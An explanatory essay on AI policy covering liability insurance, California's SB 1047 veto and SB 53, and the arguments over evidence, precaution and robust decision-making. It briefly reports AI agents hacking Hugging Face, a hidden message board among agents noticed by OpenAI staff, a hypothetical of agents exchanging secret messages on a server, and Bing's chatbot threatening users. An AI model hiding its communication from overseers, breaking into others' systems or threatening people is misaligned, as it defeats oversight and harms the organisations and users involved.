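Some people hope that insurers will make AI safer without waiting for legislators. Tech Policy Press points to cyber insurance, where insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a better example from anaesthesia. Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists pooled confidential claims, worked out what had gone wrong, and rewarded safer practice with premium cuts of 15–25%. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000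 in the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs must also have helped.

Insurers could produce unusually good data on AI because they know how many customers they cover and could ask how much each one uses AI. Incident databases lack these exposure figures. But a new insurer profits from knowing what its rivals don't, so it may keep its claims data to itself. Trout adds that an insurer can cut its costs by helping customers avoid blame, for instance by destroying evidence of negligence, which does nothing for the victims.

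Insurers also respond only to losses that somebody can make their customers pay for. Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that insurance probably won't work without liability behind it. A limit on the payout causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer would pay at most $2 billion:

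Expected harm: $100 billion/1,000 = $100 million a year

Insurer's expected loss: $2 billion/1,000 = $2 million a year

A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $1 million. If it cost $5 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The developer would have a reason to adopt it if it had enough assets to pay the other $98 billion, and Trout thinks the largest developers are rich enough for this to matter. An essay in Noema points out that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm once the damages would already bankrupt it.

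Trout would require the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. He would like them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have done for damage to their own plants. A mutual would have reason to inspect its members and could borrow their engineers. But five developers sharing a $100 billion loss would owe $20 billion each, and Trout estimates that about $20 billion is the most cover any company can buy from commercial insurers today. The government would have to pay for losses beyond that, or victims would go uncompensated.

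Insurers are therefore more likely to improve the safety of booking agents than to prevent catastrophes. Even for booking agents, the public will learn little unless insurers share their data. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators collect the claims data. State insurance regulators could require each insurer to report how many AI policies it has sold, how much use they cover, and the number and cost of claims. With a few hundred thousand policy-years from the whole market, even an insurer with only 50 of its own could start from a measured loss rate.

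## California's AI safety laws and the dispute over how much evidence is enough

Legislators cannot avoid a decision the way an insurer can turn away a customer whose risk it cannot price. If they pass no law, the existing rules stay in force and the public lives with the result. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by about a hundred experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but harm may come before better evidence does. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024, partly for lack of evidence, and a year later signed a milder one meant to produce evidence.

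### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

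According to Bustamante, Wiener softened the bill in August after advice from industry. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

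Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied in a statement that leading AI specialists had helped to write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no empirical basis.

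Newsom's point about size was a good one, because a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. Within months, developers were also getting better results by using more computing power when a model runs, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. His demand for evidence is harder to apply, because he did not say how much would be enough. If lawmakers are to act before a catastrophe, the evidence has to come from tests, forecasts, risk models and near misses, and people can dispute all of those.

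### What the working group recommended and SB 53 requires

Newsom asked three experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a working group on the question. The group published its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), without taking a position on any bill. It argued that evidence should include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as well as observed harm. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode.

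That comparison overstates how well anyone can forecast harm from AI. Physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, but no such theory connects a model's test scores to a number of deaths. The group's examples from tobacco and oil are more useful. Companies in both industries misrepresented what they knew about the dangers of their products, so legislators lacked evidence that already existed. The group therefore recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which AI companies disclose what they know and outsiders check it.

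Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Apart from reporting incidents, developers have these main duties:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors; a yearly review; a published reason for any material change |
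| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
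| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents; large developers also need an anonymous reporting channel |

A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large one also has yearly revenue above $500 million. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer has to write its own framework and follow it, but the law does not set how safe a model has to be.

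Legislators scaled back SB 53 before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from whistleblower protection. They also restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which made the law less useful for learning from near misses.

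Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection. Suppose an engineer repairs a crashed server and discovers that AI agents have been using it to exchange messages in secret. SB 53 may not protect her if she reports this, because her job is to maintain servers. An older California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, but a dangerous discovery may not involve anything illegal.

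The working group had also recommended a *safe harbour*, a promise that companies won't sue or ban outside researchers for testing a model in good faith, but SB 53 does not include one. Developers only have to say how they use outside assessors, so they can still choose who examines their models.

### The first year

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in its framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

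OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under a separate framework of its own, but the Midas Project points out that that framework does not cover loss of control. If the accusation is right, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, very little for a company of its size. A company can also reduce its chance of breaking such a law by promising less.

The law has been less successful at collecting reports of incidents, since state officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger version. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026)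 reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and testing. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. That definition would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the secret message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. A total of zero would be weak evidence of safety, because hundreds of AI agents can break into another company without the break-in being counted.

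*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the law a critical first step but says California needs better ways of assessing models and fuller information on serious incidents. (One author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.) But according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government opposes state rules because it fears they will slow AI down. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a draft bill in Congress that would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. If it passed, the states might lose their main source of evidence just as the first yearly reports came out.

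### Waiting for demonstrated risk

Some people would regulate only demonstrated dangers. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of older technology. Restricting a chatbot protects nobody if it only repeats what a search engine already finds. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended concentrating on marginal risk. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and sixteen others proposed requiring strong evidence for policies that commit a government heavily, which leaves room for cheap, reversible ones on weaker evidence. In a 2025 *Science* article, Bommasani and colleagues added that policy should help produce evidence faster.

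Premature rules can delay useful products, occupy safety staff with paperwork and aim at the wrong thing, as a limit based on training may have done. They can also be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around them. The Active Site trial supports this concern. Virologists had predicted that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5% did, so a legislature that relied on the prediction would have overestimated the danger.

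Narayanan and Kapoor, whose doubts about uncalibrated probabilities apply to any forecast of catastrophe, recommend *resilience* in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). This means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Governments can fix vulnerable software and prepare for epidemics without first deciding how dangerous a particular model is. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so the money would not be wasted if the forecasts were wrong.

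An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related case for starting with the harm and working back to its causes. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences. But weak public services and crumbling infrastructure, which better levees do not fix, had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a filter on a chatbot's answers may do little for a lonely user whose long conversations gradually make the filter less effective.

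Resilience is worth funding under almost any view of AI, but it takes time to build. A hospital can take years to replace old software, while a new model can find the flaws in that software within a day. Some harms, such as a new virus that spreads before anyone has a vaccine, would kill many people even with good defences in place.

Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is biased towards doing nothing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, and many depend on money from the companies whose products they study. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy did not list the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, who included Li.

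Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but a company that benefits may still be right that the evidence is weak.

### Taking precautions

Under the *precautionary principle*, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a version for the environment that covered only cost-effective measures. A stricter version would forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

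The case for precaution is that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule but cannot undo an epidemic, although repeal doesn't recover what the rule cost in the meantime. Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate that a good record offers limited reassurance. Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the equation behind the rule of three, nine successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

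California is now considering such precautions. On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced several AI bills, including SB 11, which would impose a moratorium. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) analyses another bill, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power developers devote to AI research, make them wait before using a new model for that research, and potentially let the government cap how far or how fast AI capabilities advance.

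The standard objection to the strict precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made at length, is that precautions carry risks too. Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals make ten serious dosing errors a year, and an AI dosing system would reduce the total to two. Banning the system until its makers prove it safe would prevent those two errors but allow the ten. The principle rules out the system because it could harm patients, and rules out the ban for the same reason, so it gives the regulator no guidance.

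Limits on frontier models could do harm in similar ways, by delaying medical research or by moving AI development to places with weaker safeguards. Sunstein's objection defeats the strict principle but not the Rio version, which already requires a measure's benefits to justify its drawbacks. Its supporters therefore have to estimate those drawbacks and the size of the danger, and the lack of data makes both difficult.

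### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues try to avoid the choice by separating two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while *process* rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because process rules reduce it.

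They propose fifteen goals, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the goals in February 2025, while the United States met only one, by having a government AI institute. SB 53 at least partly meets about half of the fifteen goals.

The distinction between disclosure rules and bans is also relevant to Newsom's complaint about size. SB 53 uses almost the same computing threshold as the bill he vetoed, but a badly placed threshold matters less in a disclosure law. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to write some unnecessary documents, whereas a ban on such models could keep a useful medicine off the market.

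Companies might respond by writing less down, because a victim's lawyers could use candid records in court. Casper and colleagues conclude that documentation has to be compulsory, since candid companies would otherwise put themselves at a disadvantage. They answer the complaint that disclosure will lead to stricter rules by arguing that it would do so only if it persuaded legislators that those rules were necessary.

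That is a convincing answer to the complaint, but it also shows a weakness in the approach, because disclosure protects people only if somebody acts on it. The legislature could receive a well-written report on a growing danger every January without acting on any of them.

### What waiting costs

A small calculation makes it easier to see where the three sides disagree. Suppose that a precaution costs 10, in any unit, and completely prevents a certain harm. The hazard is real with probability 0.2. If legislators wait, they will learn whether it is real, but a real hazard has a probability q of striking first. If it doesn't strike first, they pay 10 for the precaution then. If it isn't real, they pay nothing. With a harm of 100:

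Acting now: 10

Waiting: 0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 18q

Waiting has the lower average loss when 2 + 18q is less than 10, or when q is below about 0.44. If the harm is 1,000, the average loss from waiting is 2 + 198q, and q has to be below about 0.04 for waiting to be the better choice.

If the harm could never occur before legislators acted, waiting would cost only 2 on average, because they would adopt the precaution only in the one case in five where they needed it. The saving of 8 is the *value of waiting*. For the larger harm, even a 1 in 20 chance of acting too late cancels that saving.

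Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Harm of 100: wait if q is below | Harm of 1,000: wait if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Precaution costs 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Precaution costs 30 | Always wait | 0.12 |
| Hazard is real with probability 0.05 | Always wait | 0.19 |
| Hazard is real with probability 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Precaution prevents only half the harm | Always wait | 0.08 |

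People who argue about the evidence are often arguing about different numbers in this table. Newsom and the federal government worry about the cost of the precaution, which would be far higher for a cap on AI capabilities than for a published safety framework. Specialists also disagree about whether the hazard is real. Bommasani and colleagues found that some thought large-scale harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Supporters of resilience want to reduce the harm. If it fell from 100 to 50, waiting would cost less than taking the precaution at any value of q below 1.

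Mowshowitz supports SB 27, though he writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He is now willing to accept that risk because he thinks AI capable of improving itself could be less than a year away. He still thinks the precaution could be costly, but he expects less time to learn whether it is necessary.

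The calculation also assumes that waiting will show whether a hazard is real, which Casper and colleagues dispute. Suppose an investigation misses one real hazard in ten, and every missed hazard eventually strikes. Even if no hazard strikes before the investigation ends, legislators will be too late for one real hazard in ten. That rate of 0.1 exceeds the limit of 0.04 for a harm of 1,000, so they should not wait for an investigation that unreliable.

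However, the calculation leaves out the possibility of repealing a precaution. If legislators could recover half the cost after learning that the hazard wasn't real, acting now would cost 6 on average instead of 10. For a harm of 100, waiting would then cost less only if q was below 0.22. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than a permanent one.

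### Choosing without agreed odds

If nobody can agree on the probabilities, a legislature can look for a policy that does tolerably well across many of them. *Robust decision-making*, which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, is a systematic method for doing this. Analysts test each policy in a wide range of possible futures, find the ones in which it fails badly, and change the policy to deal with them. Water agencies have used the method to plan for droughts they cannot forecast.

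The same method works on the example above. Add a third policy, a disclosure rule that costs 1 and halves q because legislators learn about real hazards sooner. The probability that the hazard is real stays at 0.2, and the table gives the average cost of each policy:

| Possible future | Precaution now | Wait | Disclosure, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100, slow hazard (q = 0.05) | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
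| Harm of 100, fast hazard (q = 0.5) | 10 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Harm of 1,000, slow hazard | 10 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Harm of 1,000, fast hazard | 10 | 101 | 52.5 |
| Harm of 100, slow hazard, precaution costs 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 11.3 |

Disclosure has the lowest total loss, or comes within 1 of the lowest, in four of the five futures. It fails badly when the hazard is fast and extreme, because the harm too often comes before anyone has read the reports. Immediate precaution does much better in that case but is very wasteful in the last of the five futures.

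California could combine disclosure requirements for every frontier developer with immediate precautions reserved for the few hazards that could be both fast and extreme, such as help with biological weapons. It could also specify in law which findings would trigger stricter rules, so that a worrying report would have consequences without a new political fight. Under SB 53, developers choose the thresholds in their own frameworks, and no finding obliges the state to act.

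Robust decision-making still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose which futures to test. An industry group could add more futures in which precautions are ruinously expensive, and a safety group could add more in which the hazard causes harm within weeks. But each group would have to publish the futures it chose, and legislators could then ask why it considers them plausible.
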